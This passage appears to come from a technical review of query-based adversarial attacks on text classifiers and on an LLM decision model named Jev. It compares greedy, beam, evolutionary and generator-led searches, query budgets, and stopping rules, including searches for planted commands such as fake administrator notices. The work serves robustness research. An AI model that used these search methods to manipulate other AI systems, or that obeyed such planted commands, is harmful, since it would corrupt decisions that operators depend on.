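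A masked language model such as BERT can propose words that fit the context. It is trained to fill in hidden words, so its suggestions are usually more natural than those from a synonym list. But they may not preserve the meaning, since both "wonderful" and "rude" fit in "The staff were ___".

In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train the masked model to propose words that lower one particular target's probability for the correct answer. During training, they replace words at random positions and reward the masked model according to how far that probability falls. They update only about 0.6 million of the masked model's 109.5 million parameters. To attack a new text, they pick the three words with the highest deletion importance, try up to 40 proposals for each, and keep the one that lowers the correct answer's probability most.

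They tested this on natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the standard SNLI dataset, the trained attacker left 2.0% of the target's answers correct after an average of 13 queries. The same attacker without training left 5.7% correct after 18 queries, and TextFooler left 4.0% after 60. On two versions of the MNLI dataset, training reduced the target's remaining accuracy from 3.0% to 0.9% and from 2.1% to 0.8%. These counts exclude the queries used for training, so an attacker with only a few texts to edit might not save any queries overall.

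The low accuracies may also be partly due to edits that changed the correct answer. The training method can include a reward for similar meaning, but Chen and colleagues gave it no weight in their final settings.

Attacks on Jev mostly add text instead of replacing words. Liu and colleagues build suffixes from about 110 words that often occur in instructions, headings and framing phrases. They substitute, insert, delete, swap or copy words at random, and sometimes insert a random string of characters. Most of the results are useless, but a computer can produce them faster than Jev can answer. Using a language model to write the candidates would slow the search.

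Hu and colleagues accept that delay in return for better proposals. Their generator, DeepSeek Flash, takes the question and the correct answer and writes a whole argument, opinion or command of 30 to 180 words. For targeted methods, it also receives the wrong answer the attacker wants. The new text can go at the start, middle or end of one of the request's three most relevant fields, or into a separate note.

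### Greedy and beam search

Greedy search tests every available edit, keeps the one that lowers the correct answer's probability most, and repeats from the edited text. It never undoes an edit it has accepted. Beam search does the same but keeps the best b texts after each round, so greedy search is beam search with b = 1.

Suppose a yes/no model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.80. An attacker has three possible edits, A, B and C, and may use two of them.

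| Edits applied | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| A | 0.70 |
| B | 0.74 |
| C | 0.78 |
| A and B | 0.63 |
| A and C | 0.60 |
| B and C | 0.41 |

Greedy search tests each of the three edits alone and keeps A. It then tests A with B and A with C, and ends at 0.60. The decision is still correct, so the attacker might conclude that it is robust.

A beam of two keeps both A and B after the first round. In the second round it also tests B with C, which reaches 0.41 and flips the decision. This uses six queries, one more than greedy search. B and C might be replacements for "wonderful" and "superb", where replacing only one of the words has little effect. A beam of two would still miss a pair whose members both ranked third or lower on their own.

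The number of edits to test rises quickly with text length. Suppose again that a text has 20 words with 10 replacements each, and that the search can change each word at most once. Greedy search tests 200 edits in the first round, 190 in the second, and so on, for a total of up to 2,100. Beam search with a beam of eight can test up to 15,400, because every round after the first starts from eight texts.

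Many attacks avoid most of these queries by ranking the words once and then working down the list. At each word, they test the 10 replacements and keep the best. This takes at most 221 queries, including the 21 for the ranking. The number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas in full greedy or beam search it grows with the square of the length.

Greedy search does well when edits have diminishing returns, meaning that an edit never lowers the probability more after other edits than it would alone. If, in addition, no edit ever raises the probability, a standard result in optimisation guarantees that greedy search achieves at least half of the largest fall possible with the same number of edits. Yoo and colleagues suggest that word swaps on models like BERT may come close to having diminishing returns. The three edits above do not have them, because C lowers the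 probability by 0.02 on its own but by 0.33 after B.

### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a larger pool of candidates than a beam search does and can combine two of them. In the example above, it could combine B and C directly as long as both were in the pool, even if neither ranked first.

Liu and colleagues use a pool of 16 survivors. To flip a correct "yes" on one document, their algorithm goes through these steps:

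1. Start with a single seed text as the suffix.
2. Choose parents from the survivors, with a higher chance for those ranked higher, and make 64 new suffixes by applying one to three random edits to each parent.
3. Discard suffixes that contain a banned subject word or exceed 32 tokens, and replace them.
4. Append each new suffix to the document and ask Jev for the probability of "no".
5. Rank the old survivors and the new suffixes together, with those that flip the answer first, and keep the best 16.
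6. Return to step 2 until a flip holds up in repeated calls or the budget runs out.

Because old survivors compete with new suffixes, a bad round can't lose the best result so far. After every ten rounds without improvement, the algorithm applies one more edit to each new suffix to explore further from the survivors. Once it has a confirmed flip, it tries to shorten the suffix by deleting words from right to left. A budget of 2,000 candidates allows about 31 rounds.

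The suffixes this search found depend on exact combinations of words. When Liu and colleagues changed the wording or order of the universal suffixes, the share of documents the suffixes flipped fell from 43% to at most 4%. A search that kept only one candidate at each step could easily discard words that help only in combination, so keeping a pool of candidates makes sense for this kind of edit.

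The starting text matters too. For the nine main datasets, every single-document search began with the strongest seed from earlier searches on emails. Five of the nine universal suffixes kept that seed's full sentence pattern.

Even so, the search can miss flips that exist. On DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, separate searches for each document flipped only 5% of the targets, but one universal suffix flipped 63% of other documents from the same dataset. Most of the separate searches had therefore probably missed a suffix that would have worked. The universal search could make 50,000 queries, testing 5,000 candidates on ten documents each, compared with 2,000 queries for a single document. Averaging over ten documents also reduces the random variation in Jev's probabilities from about 0.035 to 0.01, which makes small improvements easier to recognise.

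### Generator-led search

When a language model writes the candidates, the search can pass it the earlier results as text. Hu and colleagues do this in rounds of 24 proposals:

1. Give the generator the unedited question, the correct answer, the attacker's target if there is one, and every earlier candidate with its loss.
2. Ask for 24 new edits, including at least two new angles.
3. Drop malformed, oversized and duplicate proposals, and send each of the others to Jev once.
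4. Compare the new edits with the best one so far, rank wrong answers above correct ones and then by loss, and keep the winner.
5. Stop if the answer is wrong by a clear margin or the budget can't cover another round. Otherwise, add the results to the history and return to step 1.

For arguments and commands, the budget of 96 queries allows four rounds. Successful searches for these edits took a median of 24 queries, while the successful suffix searches by Liu and colleagues took a median of 1,380. The two searches produced different kinds of text and used different questions, so the difference in medians doesn't measure the value of the generator alone. A model that understands the question plausibly writes a useful argument far more often than random changes produce a useful suffix.

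The search keeps the best edit, but every new proposal starts from the unedited question, so only the history links one round to the next. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, add new sentences to promising earlier edits.

It is unclear how much the history helps. Xu and colleagues found no gain in their experiment from showing the writing model the earlier probabilities. On a sample of questions, Hu and colleagues' full search flipped 43.2% of decisions and a single proposal flipped 13.1%, but they attribute the gain to the larger budget, the choice among candidates and the feedback together. A simpler search that drew all 96 proposals without any history might do nearly as well.

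### Success by kind of edit

Hu and colleagues used searches other than the generator-led one for some of the twelve methods. They chose character edits and synonyms greedily, starting with the most important words, and used a beam search for paraphrases. To reorder options or evidence, they searched over the possible orders. The table gives success rates after the validity review for five kinds of edit and for all twelve together. The last column shows the range over eight open models, which received the edits found on Jev without further search.

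| Edit | Search | Query budget | Success on Jev | Success on eight open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits | greedy | 1,024 | 24.1% | 6.7% to 12.7% |
| Synonyms | greedy | 256 | 9.1% | 3.2% to 10.4% |
| Paraphrase | beam | 64 | 8.0% | 5.3% to 13.6% |
| Flawed argument | generator-led | 96 | 77.2% | 55.0% to 96.0% |
| Direct command | generator-led | 96 | 92.0% | 52.8% to 89.7% |
| All twelve methods | | | 46.3% | 34.0% to 51.7% |

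Arguments and commands did better than character edits and synonyms despite having smaller budgets, so budget can't explain the gap. The type of search could explain part of it. A better search for synonyms might raise their rate from 9.1%, but probably not to anywhere near 77.2%.

A keyword filter found phrases typical of commands in only 17 of the 536 flawed arguments that counted, and the other arguments still flipped 77.6% of decisions. A defence that looks for instructions in the text would therefore miss most of them. Commands gave the attacker more control, however. On multiple-choice questions, they produced the wrong answer the attacker had chosen in 92.2% of cases, compared with 71.0% for arguments.

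The transfer results help separate weaknesses of Jev from those of typed decision models in general. Flawed arguments did better on five of the eight open models than on Jev, and they were the strongest of the twelve methods on five of the open models. Since no search took place on those models, the arguments must exploit something the models share. Character edits were at most half as successful on most of the open models as on Jev. Successful searches for these edits took a median of 578 queries on Jev and probably found peculiarities in how Jev processes particular misspellings.

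Adding near-miss options had the opposite pattern, flipping only 8.3% of Jev's decisions but between 17.3% and 83.9% of the open models' decisions. The two highest rates came from models that compare the meaning of the text with that of each option. These models have trouble telling nearly identical options apart. Tests on Jev alone would have made this edit look weak.

Transfer rates are lower bounds because a search on each open model would find more flips. The rates also cover different questions for each model, since three of the eight models answered only 48% to 55% of the unedited questions correctly.

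None of the eight models had gone through reinforcement learning, which TypeSafe used to train Jev, so Hu and colleagues sent the same edits to two pairs of related models. The models in the first pair differed only in a short stage of reinforcement learning, and the edits succeeded 45.7% of the time on both. In the second pair, the newer model had also learned to reason before answering. The edits succeeded 2.6 percentage points more often on that model overall, and the whole rise came from planted commands, which succeeded 7.5 points more often. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore did not protect these models, and it did not appear to cause the weakness either.

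### Search methods on equal candidate sets

A new attack often changes both the search method and the set of allowed edits, so a higher success rate may come from looser limits on the edits rather than a better search. For example, Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with the earlier genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, but the two attacks filtered replacements differently. Yoo and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the search methods on the same models with the same replacements and filters. The results below are for BERT with WordNet synonyms, and the query counts are averages over successful attacks.

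| Search | Success on Yelp reviews | Queries | Success on short film reviews | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
| Greedy over all words | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam of eight | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

The genetic algorithm evolves a population of 60 texts. Particle swarm optimisation also keeps 60 texts, and mixes each one with its own best version so far and with the best text in the whole population.

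On the short reviews, beam search with a width of eight matched the two population methods with far fewer queries. On the longer Yelp reviews, particle swarm scored 7.6 points higher than beam search but used three times as many queries. Ranking the words first scored about 13 points lower than beam search but used 40 times fewer queries. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two. For longer texts, they recommend word ranking unless the attacker can make enough queries for beam search or particle swarm.

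The genetic algorithm did poorly throughout the study. It used more queries than the beam of eight in 11 of 15 combinations and had a higher success rate in only one.

Yin and colleagues found almost the reverse when the edits introduced grammatical errors. With the same possible edits for each method, greedy search flipped 31.3% of BERT's decisions about whether two sentences mean the same thing, beam search flipped 31.8% and the genetic algorithm flipped 59.0%.

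This is probably because the two studies mean different things by beam search. Yoo and colleagues' version can change any word in each round. Yin and colleagues' greedy and beam searches both work down a fixed list of words ranked by deletion importance, and can change at most 15% of the words. In a 20-word sentence, changing the first three listed words that have an available error can reach that limit. The genetic algorithm doesn't have to follow this order. It also took so long that Yin and colleagues left it out on their two largest datasets, so the search methods took different amounts of time even under the same edit limit.

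Yin and colleagues also inserted random errors at the frequencies found in the learners' essays. These errors changed 14.5% of the words, more than the genetic algorithm's 8.8%, but flipped only 3.7% of decisions. Most of the damage in this experiment therefore came from choosing which errors to insert and where, rather than from the amount of editing.

These comparisons used BERT and older classifiers, and every edit was a small change to existing words, so they don't show which search works best on Jev with whole-sentence edits. Comparing Hu and colleagues' results with those of Liu and colleagues can't show this either, because the two teams used different edits as well as different searches.

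### Reusing earlier attacks

An attacker who edits many texts can save queries by remembering what worked before. In BufferSearch, Lv and colleagues keep a table of every replacement they have tried and how much it lowered the correct label's probability each time. If the same word turns up in a later text with the same label, they test only the replacements with the best record.

They first find the replacement at the 30% mark when ranked by average effect, which they call the pivot. Another replacement c stays on the list only if a statistical test finds its effect clearly larger than the pivot's:

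t = (mean effect of c − mean effect of pivot) / √(s²(c)/n(c) + s²(pivot)/n(pivot)),

where s² is the variance of the recorded effects and n is their number. The test needs no queries. If a word has 50 synonyms, at most about 15 remain to be tried.

BufferSearch ranks words and builds its initial synonym lists the same way TextFooler does, so comparing the two mostly isolates the effect of BufferSearch's table. Across three datasets and three models, Lv and colleagues found that BufferSearch used 32.6% fewer queries than TextFooler on average, but was slightly weaker in most cases. On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell to 10.5% under BufferSearch and 9.5% under TextFooler.

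The saving in queries was 40% to 47% on short film reviews but only 22% to 28% on IMDB's long ones, where ranking the words takes more queries. Both are much less than the 70% that the shorter lists might suggest, because the attack still uses one query per word for the ranking and tests the full list for words it hasn't encountered before. A larger table helped only slightly.

Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, build a dictionary of damaging word swaps from earlier data before they attack a sentiment model. They report a 99.70% success rate with an average of 27.49 queries, over 30% fewer than the closest competing attack. Success rates are hard to compare across studies unless the allowed swaps are the same. When Yoo and colleagues changed only the synonym source, the success rate of one greedy search on BERT rose from 39.5% to 93.2%.

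Methods that prepare in advance also leave part of that work out of their reported query counts. BufferSearch fills its table during the attacks it reports, so its count includes the queries used for learning, while RL-ATTACK's count leaves them out. Preparation adds much less work per text for an attacker with thousands of texts than for an attacker with only one.

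## How the query budget shapes the success rate

An attack that fails after 24 queries may succeed after 96, so a success rate means little without the query budget. Researchers also measure budgets differently, and a query count can leave out preparation and other work.

### What counts towards the budget

The most common unit for the query budget is a call to the attacked model. This unit suits attacks on a paid service, because the provider charges for calls and can limit them. Other possible units are accepted candidates, edit steps and computing time.

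The amount of work in a single call also varies between studies. Liu and colleagues ask four questions about the document in each request, so a search of 2,000 queries returns 8,000 answers, although the search uses three of the four only to break ties. Hu and colleagues ask one question per request. Xu and colleagues count an evaluation even when an identical earlier request has already supplied the answer, so their main experiments on Jev used 37,277 evaluations but only 29,532 different requests.

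Xu and colleagues' query budget limits the number of accepted candidates, the background sentences that pass their validity check. Across the four systems they attacked, a language model wrote 68,912 proposals, of which 60,685 reached the attacked model. The other 12% don't count toward the budget, although the attacker still has to write and check them. Including writing and checking, the attack used about three model calls for each one that counted toward the budget.

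This rule also changes where the curve starts. A single sentence moved 16.9% of Jev's correct decisions to the chosen wrong option when a rejected proposal counted as a failure, and 20.9% when the attacker could replace a rejected sentence before the count began. Chance probably explains much of the difference, since only 120 of 2,898 single proposals across the four systems never reached the attacked model.

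Edit steps are the changes that the search keeps. For a text of 20 words with 10 possible replacements each, greedy search needs 570 calls to make three edits (200, then 190, then 180). A limit of three edits therefore restricts how much the text can differ from the original, but hardly restricts how many calls the attacker can make.

Attacks that use a language model to write candidates have an advantage over random changes when both get the same number of queries, but random changes may do better when both get the same computing time. The suffix search by Liu and colleagues makes 2,000 queries in 1.5 to 2.6 minutes, with six to eight requests running in parallel. If a language model needed three seconds to write each candidate, a single copy would write only 30 to 52 in that time.

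A search may also be unable to use its whole budget. In the generator-led search by Hu and colleagues, a round of 24 proposals starts only if 24 more queries fit in the budget. The budget for near-miss options is 64, which allows two full rounds. The search then ends with 16 queries unused, unless the software has dropped enough malformed or duplicate proposals before sending them to leave room for a third round. The budget for arguments is 96, which is one and a half times as large but allows four full rounds, twice as many.

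The unit used to measure the budget matters even more for a universal suffix. Liu and colleagues set a budget of 5,000 candidates for a universal search, which amounts to 50,000 queries, enough for separate searches on 25 documents. An attacker with more than 25 documents therefore uses fewer queries with the universal search, and none of them involve the documents under attack.

### Success after repeated tries

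Suppose each try has the same chance p of flipping a decision, and the tries are independent. The attack fails only if every try fails, which has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ after n tries. Therefore

success after n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Inputs differ in how easy they are to attack. If input i has its own chance pᵢ, the expected success rate over N inputs is the average

success rate = (1/N) × the sum of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ] over all inputs.

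Suppose each try has a 0.1 chance of success on half the inputs and a 0.005 chance on the other half. The table compares this mixed set with one in which every input has the average chance, 0.0525.

| Tries | Easy half | Hard half | All inputs | If every input had the average chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 24 | 92% | 11% | 52% | 73% |
| 96 | 100% | 38% | 69% | 99% |
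| 1,000 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Extrapolating from the average first-try rate would predict a 99% success rate after 96 tries, but the actual rate is 69%. Extra tries add little once the easy inputs have flipped, and the hard inputs need far more tries.

The curve flattens for the same reason. The success rate rises by 46 percentage points between the first try and the 24th, but by only 17 points over the next 72. By the 24th try, 92% of the inputs that haven't flipped belong to the hard half. Each remaining input still has a 0.5% chance of flipping per try, so 1,000 tries would flip nearly all of them.

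If the hard half of the inputs were immune, the success rate would be 46% after 24 tries and 50% after 96. Those rates are 6 and 19 points lower than if that half were merely hard, and a small test could easily miss the 6-point difference.

A failed search on one input leaves similar uncertainty. After n failures, the largest chance per try that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

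For 96 failures this is 3.1%. If the true chance were that high, another 96 tries would succeed 95% of the time.

These formulas assume that later tries learn nothing from earlier ones. When a search builds on its results, the chance changes from one try to the next, and

success after n tries = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If tries are independent and each succeeds on input i with probability pᵢ, then after n tries, one more raises the success rate by the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all inputs. This gain can only shrink as n grows, so a success curve that becomes steeper is a sign that the search is building on earlier progress.

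### Success rates at increasing budgets

In one experiment by Xu and colleagues, the tries were close to independent. A language model wrote single background sentences for each of Jev's 508 correct decisions, always starting from the original text and without seeing earlier results. The table compares this with their full search, which adds sentences to promising earlier edits. All rates are for the wrong option fixed in advance.

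| Accepted calls | Jev, independent sentences | Jev, full search | OpenSourceJev, full search | Von, full search | Plain Qwen, full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 39.6% | 40.4% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 42.5% |
| 32 | 44.3% | 51.4% | 61.0% | 64.9% | 55.8% |
| 48 | 46.7% | 57.3% | 68.3% | 70.7% | 60.7% |
| 64 | 48.0% | 61.4% | 72.6% | 73.2% | 64.9% |

On real inputs, some decisions flip with almost any suitable sentence, while many stay the same with nearly all of them. When the sentences were independent, the first accepted one flipped 20.9% of decisions. If every decision had had that chance of flipping with each sentence, 16 sentences would have flipped about 98% of them, but they flipped 39.6%.

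At 16 calls, the two searches on Jev had flipped almost the same number of decisions, 201 and 205, because the full search, like the independent one, starts its first 16 proposals from the original text. By 64 calls, 75 decisions had flipped only under the full search, seven only under the independent search, and 189 under neither.

The 13.4-point difference is due to length as well as feedback, because the full search can add up to four sentences and the independent search only one. The full search flipped 211 decisions using one added sentence each, fewer than the 244 that the independent search flipped, so its entire lead came from longer additions.

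The earlier comparison of ways to choose which edits to extend gives a rough idea of how much feedback contributed. In that test, which weighted the seven datasets equally, the search succeeded 56.4% of the time without the margin and 63.6% with it. The independent sentences succeeded 49.0% of the time under the same weighting. About half of the gain may therefore come from adding more sentences and half from choosing which edits to extend, although the samples differ and the margins of error are wide.

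Unequal budgets can also hide a difference between models. The success rate is 61.4% against Jev after 64 calls and 61.0% against OpenSourceJev after 32. The two models would look about equally robust in a study that gave Jev twice the budget, but at equal budgets the rate against OpenSourceJev is about 10 points higher.

On 465 pairs of a question and an attack method, the search by Hu and colleagues raised the success rate from 13.1% for a single proposal to 43.2%. Attacks whose search ended within 24 queries reached 29.0%. This figure only approximates the success rate after one round, because it omits searches that found a weak flip early and continued in order to strengthen it.

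The gain from extra queries depends on the kind of edit. Single attempts at misspellings, synonyms and paraphrases flipped only 0.8% of decisions, so nearly all the success of these edits comes from searching. Commands and similar injections already worked about a quarter of the time on the first attempt.

The sample may slightly favour the full search. Hu and colleagues drew it from pairs whose final edit had already passed their validity review, while the single proposals still had to pass. If rejected proposals counted as failures, the single proposals were held to a stricter standard.

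In the suffix searches by Liu and colleagues, the success rate instead rose faster as the searches went on. Within 2,000 queries they flipped 58 of 180 decisions (32%). The median successful search took 1,380 queries, so only about 16% of the decisions had flipped by then, and the rate doubled over the last 620. On average, independent tries cannot produce a rise that steepens like this. Most random word changes do nothing alone, but the search can accumulate useful ones until the decision flips.

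At 1,000 queries, Liu and colleagues had reached less than half the success rate they eventually reported. The rate was still rising when the query budget ended, and they describe their rates as lower bounds.

A larger budget helps only if the search can use it. In a comparison on three emails, Liu and colleagues gave three searches 1,500 queries each. The evolutionary search and a simpler one that kept only its best suffix each flipped Jev's answer on one email. The third search made random changes to the starting text and ignored Jev's answers. It never raised the probability of the wrong answer above 0.07, so a researcher who relied on it would have concluded that Jev was very robust. Tamber and colleagues also found that weak attack budgets make models look more robust than they are.

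### What median query counts leave out

Studies often report the median number of queries per successful attack. The table gives this median for each of the twelve methods Hu and colleagues used on Jev.

| Edit | Query budget | Median queries in successful searches |
|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 1,024 | 578 |
| Synonyms | 256 | 109 |
| Paraphrase | 64 | 18 |
| Added background, someone else's opinion or flawed argument | 96 | 24 |
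| Command to ignore the task or fake administrator notice | 96 | 24 |
| Command in an option's description | 96 | 20 |
| Reordered options | 128 | 24 |
| Reordered evidence | 128 | 107 |
| Near-miss options | 64 | 8 |

An attack can have a low median query count and still be weak. Successful searches for near-miss options needed a median of only eight queries, but this edit flipped just 8.3% of decisions. The rest did not flip within the query budget.

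If the median number of queries used by successful searches is close to the budget, this suggests that a larger budget would produce more successful edits. For reordered evidence, the median is 107 out of 128 queries, so many searches succeeded shortly before the limit. This figure is uncertain because only 25 questions were eligible for this edit.

The medians of 24 are also less precise than they look, because the generator-led search checks whether to stop only after a full round. A search that finds a flip on its third query still counts as 24 queries.

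The median number of queries per successful search excludes the queries used by failed searches. In their email experiments, Liu and colleagues ran 28 searches, of which 11 succeeded after a median of 1,287 queries. All 28 together used 47,183 queries, or about 4,300 for each success. The larger figure is the better guide for an attacker whose budget must also cover failed searches. A bigger budget can raise both the success rate and the median, because some searches that would have failed now succeed after many queries and are included in the median.

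A search's query count can also omit the queries that went into choosing its starting text. Four successful email searches started from a claim that someone had already reviewed the answer, and they took between 1,217 and 1,860 queries. Three later searches started from a short question about the wrong answer and took 193, 257 and 513. Liu and colleagues wrote that question after seeing what 16 earlier searches converged on, and the low counts don't include the queries from those searches.

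### Why the published rates for Jev disagree

Reported success rates vary most for planted commands. The rate was zero in Liu and colleagues' 10,240 tests, 3.5% when Wu and Lim searched through set phrases, and 92.0% when Hu and colleagues used commands found by search.

The 10,240 tests were spread across 960 different injected emails. Liu and colleagues sent each email two or three times with each of four versions of the question. They chose every injection before the first query. The result is good evidence that these standard phrases do not work on this task, but it does not measure what a search for better phrases would find.

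The query budget explains little of the gap between Wu and Lim's result and that of Hu and colleagues. Wu and Lim tried 24 variations per case. When Hu and colleagues used commands to ignore the task, at least half of their successful searches finished within 24 queries, so roughly 46% of decisions had flipped by then. The two success rates differ by more than 40 percentage points even at a similar number of queries.

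Adapting to the model's answers cannot explain the whole gap either, because many of Hu and colleagues' commands worked before any search. A likely reason for the difference is that a language model had tailored these commands to the question, while the other two teams used standard phrases.

The task may affect the success rate as much as the query budget does. When Xu and colleagues ran one search method on seven datasets, it flipped 40.0% of Jev's correct decisions about legal arguments and 85.7% of those about which tool to use. The success rate of Liu and colleagues' suffix searches ranged from 5% on encyclopedia entries to 65% on short questions. Differences this large could explain much of the gap between two studies' results, even if both used the same attack.

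The general type of task is a poor guide to the success rate, though. Wu and Lim also tested tool choice, where Xu and colleagues had their highest rate. Xu and colleagues added sentences to the user's message and targeted whichever wrong tool Jev already gave the highest probability. Wu and Lim could change only the output of a tool, and the benchmark fixed their target. Jev may respond differently to text in those two places, and it is easier to make Jev choose a tool that already has a fair probability.

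The zero result also held beyond the email question. Liu and colleagues added five standard injections to documents from eleven other datasets, and none of the 1,620 combinations changed the answer. But the task in most of those datasets is to identify a text's topic, and those answers may be harder to change than answers to the support and moderation questions that Hu and colleagues used.

Studies also differ in which decisions they attack. Liu and colleagues ran their suffix searches only on documents where Jev gave the correct answer a probability of at least 0.8, while Xu and colleagues accepted any correct decision. In Xu and colleagues' data, the success rate on Jev falls from 61.4% to 54.6% if only decisions with an initial probability of at least 0.7 count, and to 45.5% with a cut-off of 0.9. A cut-off of 0.8 would probably give a rate between those two, so if the same pattern held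 in both studies, the cut-off would explain roughly 7 to 16 points of the 29-point difference between their overall results.

Eligibility also distorts the comparison between Jev and the plain Qwen scorer, whose overall rates are only 3.5 points apart. On the 243 test items where both started with a correct decision, the rates were 64.6% for Qwen and 53.5% for Jev, a gap of 11.1 points. This supports the suspicion that Qwen's overall rate benefited from easier items.

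Validity rules matter less for planted commands. In their review, Hu and colleagues removed about 31% of the commands that told the model to ignore its task. Counting these as failures would lower the success rate from 92.0% to about 64%, still far above the other results. Even if all 320 tests that Liu and colleagues excluded as ambiguous had flipped, their overall rate would have been only 3%.

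The papers cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the task, because each team tested its own commands on its own questions. A direct test would pair the commands Hu and colleagues wrote with the emails Liu and colleagues used, and the standard injections with the *JevAdvBench* questions, using the same number of calls for each. The wording would be the main cause if the standard injections still failed on those questions, and the task would be if they succeeded.

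## When a search stops and how a success is confirmed

Even with the same query budget, whether a search stops at its first flip or keeps going affects how many queries it uses when it succeeds and how far its edit goes past the flip point. The stopping rule also affects the success rate, because a model's probabilities vary from call to call and a search can mistake chance variation for a flip.

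### Four stopping rules

Suppose the correct answer to a yes/no question is "yes". An attacker has 96 queries and tests edits in rounds of 24, sending each edit once. For the best edit so far, the table shows the probability of "no" in that single call and the average probability the attacker would get from many calls.

| Queries used | Single reading | Average over many calls |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
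| 48 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 72 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 96 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

A search that stops at the first flip ends after 24 queries, with an edit that flipped the model's answer once by chance. The model still answers "yes" on most calls. Counting this edit as a success makes the reported success rate too high, but retesting it and recording a failure makes the rate too low, because 72 more queries would have produced a real flip.

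A search that stops at a confirmed flip repeats the call for each apparent flip, for example three more times, and accepts the flip only if at least two of the repeat calls are wrong. The first edit would almost certainly fail this test and the second would probably pass, so the search ends after 54 queries, six of them for confirmation. The flip is real but weak, with an average of only 0.53.

A search that stops at a set margin, such as 0.1 past the flip point, continues until the model scores "no" at 0.6 or higher. It ends after 72 queries with an average of 0.63. The reported success rate depends on how the researcher treats weaker flips. If the budget runs out when the best edit is at 0.55, a researcher who requires the margin records a failure, while one who requires only a wrong answer records a success.

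A search that uses its whole budget to look for the highest loss reaches 0.81. This rule gives the strongest edit and usually the highest success rate on a later test, because the search can keep improving a weak flip. But every search uses 96 queries, so researchers can't tell from the query count which decisions were easy to flip unless they also log the first confirmed flip.

### How noise produces false flips

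The lucky reading after 24 queries isn't a rare accident. Suppose an edit gives the wrong answer an average probability of 0.44, and single readings follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 0.04, about the noise that Liu and colleagues measured on attacked emails. A reading above 0.5 is then 1.5 standard deviations above the average:

P(one reading above 0.5) = P(Z > (0.50 − 0.44) / 0.04) = P(Z > 1.5) = 6.7%,

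where Z is a standard normal variable. Each round of their search tests 64 new suffixes. If all 64 had an average of 0.44,

P(at least one reading above 0.5) = 1 − (1 − 0.067)⁶⁴ = 99%.

The highest of the 64 readings would be about 0.53 on average. A search that keeps the best reading therefore overstates the strength of its edit by about 0.09, even though each reading is unbiased. Any loss reported from the call that selected the edit has the same problem, so the researcher needs fresh calls to measure the loss.

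Repeating an apparent flip three times removes most of these errors. A false hit passes if at least two of the three new readings are above 0.5:

P(pass) = 3 × 0.067² × 0.933 + 0.067³ = 1.3%.

This chance applies to one false hit, and a long search may test many. Suppose a search ran 31 rounds of 64 suffixes, and every suffix had an average of 0.44. About 130 readings would be above 0.5. If the search retested every one, the chance that at least one passed would be about 82%. Liu and colleagues retest a suffix only when it becomes the new best. Ignoring their small deduction for length, a new highest reading would appear in about four of the 31 rounds (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/31), so the chance of a false pass would be about 5%.

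Their real searches probably had fewer false hits than this, because most candidates were too far below 0.5 for noise to push them above it. In the email searches, only 126 of 47,173 answers put the optimised question's wrong answer above 0.5, and the 126 probably include many of the calls that confirmed and shortened successful suffixes.

The next table gives the chance of passing three possible tests, with the same noise and independent calls.

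| Average probability of the wrong answer | One call | Two of three calls | Six of ten calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 6.7% | 1.3% | below 0.1% |
| 0.48 | 31% | 23% | 5% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 0.52 | 69% | 77% | 83% |
| 0.55 | 89% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 0.60 | 99.4% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A two-out-of-three test is enough to reject an edit at 0.44, but it passes almost a quarter of edits at 0.48 and rejects almost a quarter of edits at 0.52, which do flip the average answer. More calls make the test more accurate near the boundary. An edit that reaches 0.60 passes almost any test, so a search that continues until it is clearly past the boundary needs fewer repeated calls.

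### What the noise floor measures

Hu and colleagues measured their noise floor of 0.17% on 796 questions that Jev had answered correctly twice before the search. They sent each unedited question three more times, and Jev got four of the 2,388 calls wrong, which gives a 95% interval from 0.07% to 0.43%. The rate was 0.21% for yes/no questions, 0.10% for choices and 0.23% for levels.

The paper counts a success only when at least two of three answers are wrong, so it describes the rate for single calls as a conservative floor. If each call had an independent 0.17% chance of being wrong, a majority of three would be wrong less than once in 100,000 questions. The errors may instead cluster in a few borderline questions, but four wrong calls could still produce a wrong majority on at most two of the 796 questions, or 0.25%. Noise on unedited requests therefore can't explain a success rate of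 46.3%.

But the noise floor doesn't show how often a search produces a false flip. Jev is very confident about most unedited questions, so small variations don't change its answer. A search moves requests towards the flip point and then selects the highest readings, and near that point the same variation can change the answer on half the calls. The noise floor is a suitable comparison for an edit that does nothing and wasn't selected for its effect, such as a harmless note, but an edit found by search needs fresh calls to confirm the flip.

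### The rules in the three preprints

Hu and colleagues check their generator-led search after each round of proposals and stop it if the best edit makes the answer wrong by a margin of at least 0.1. The margin keeps a borderline flip from ending the search. If the budget runs out first, the search returns its best edit anyway. In either case, they then send that edit three more times and count a success if at least two of the answers are wrong.

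The 0.1 means something different for each type of question. On a yes/no question, the wrong answer must reach 0.6, a lead of 0.2 over the correct one. On a choice, the wrong option needs a lead of only 0.1, which with two options means 0.55 against 0.45. On a level question, the average must be at least 0.6 of a level from the reference answer. With the noise assumed above, 64 yes/no edits at 0.44 would cause a false stop about 0.2% of the time, compared with 17% for a choice between two options.

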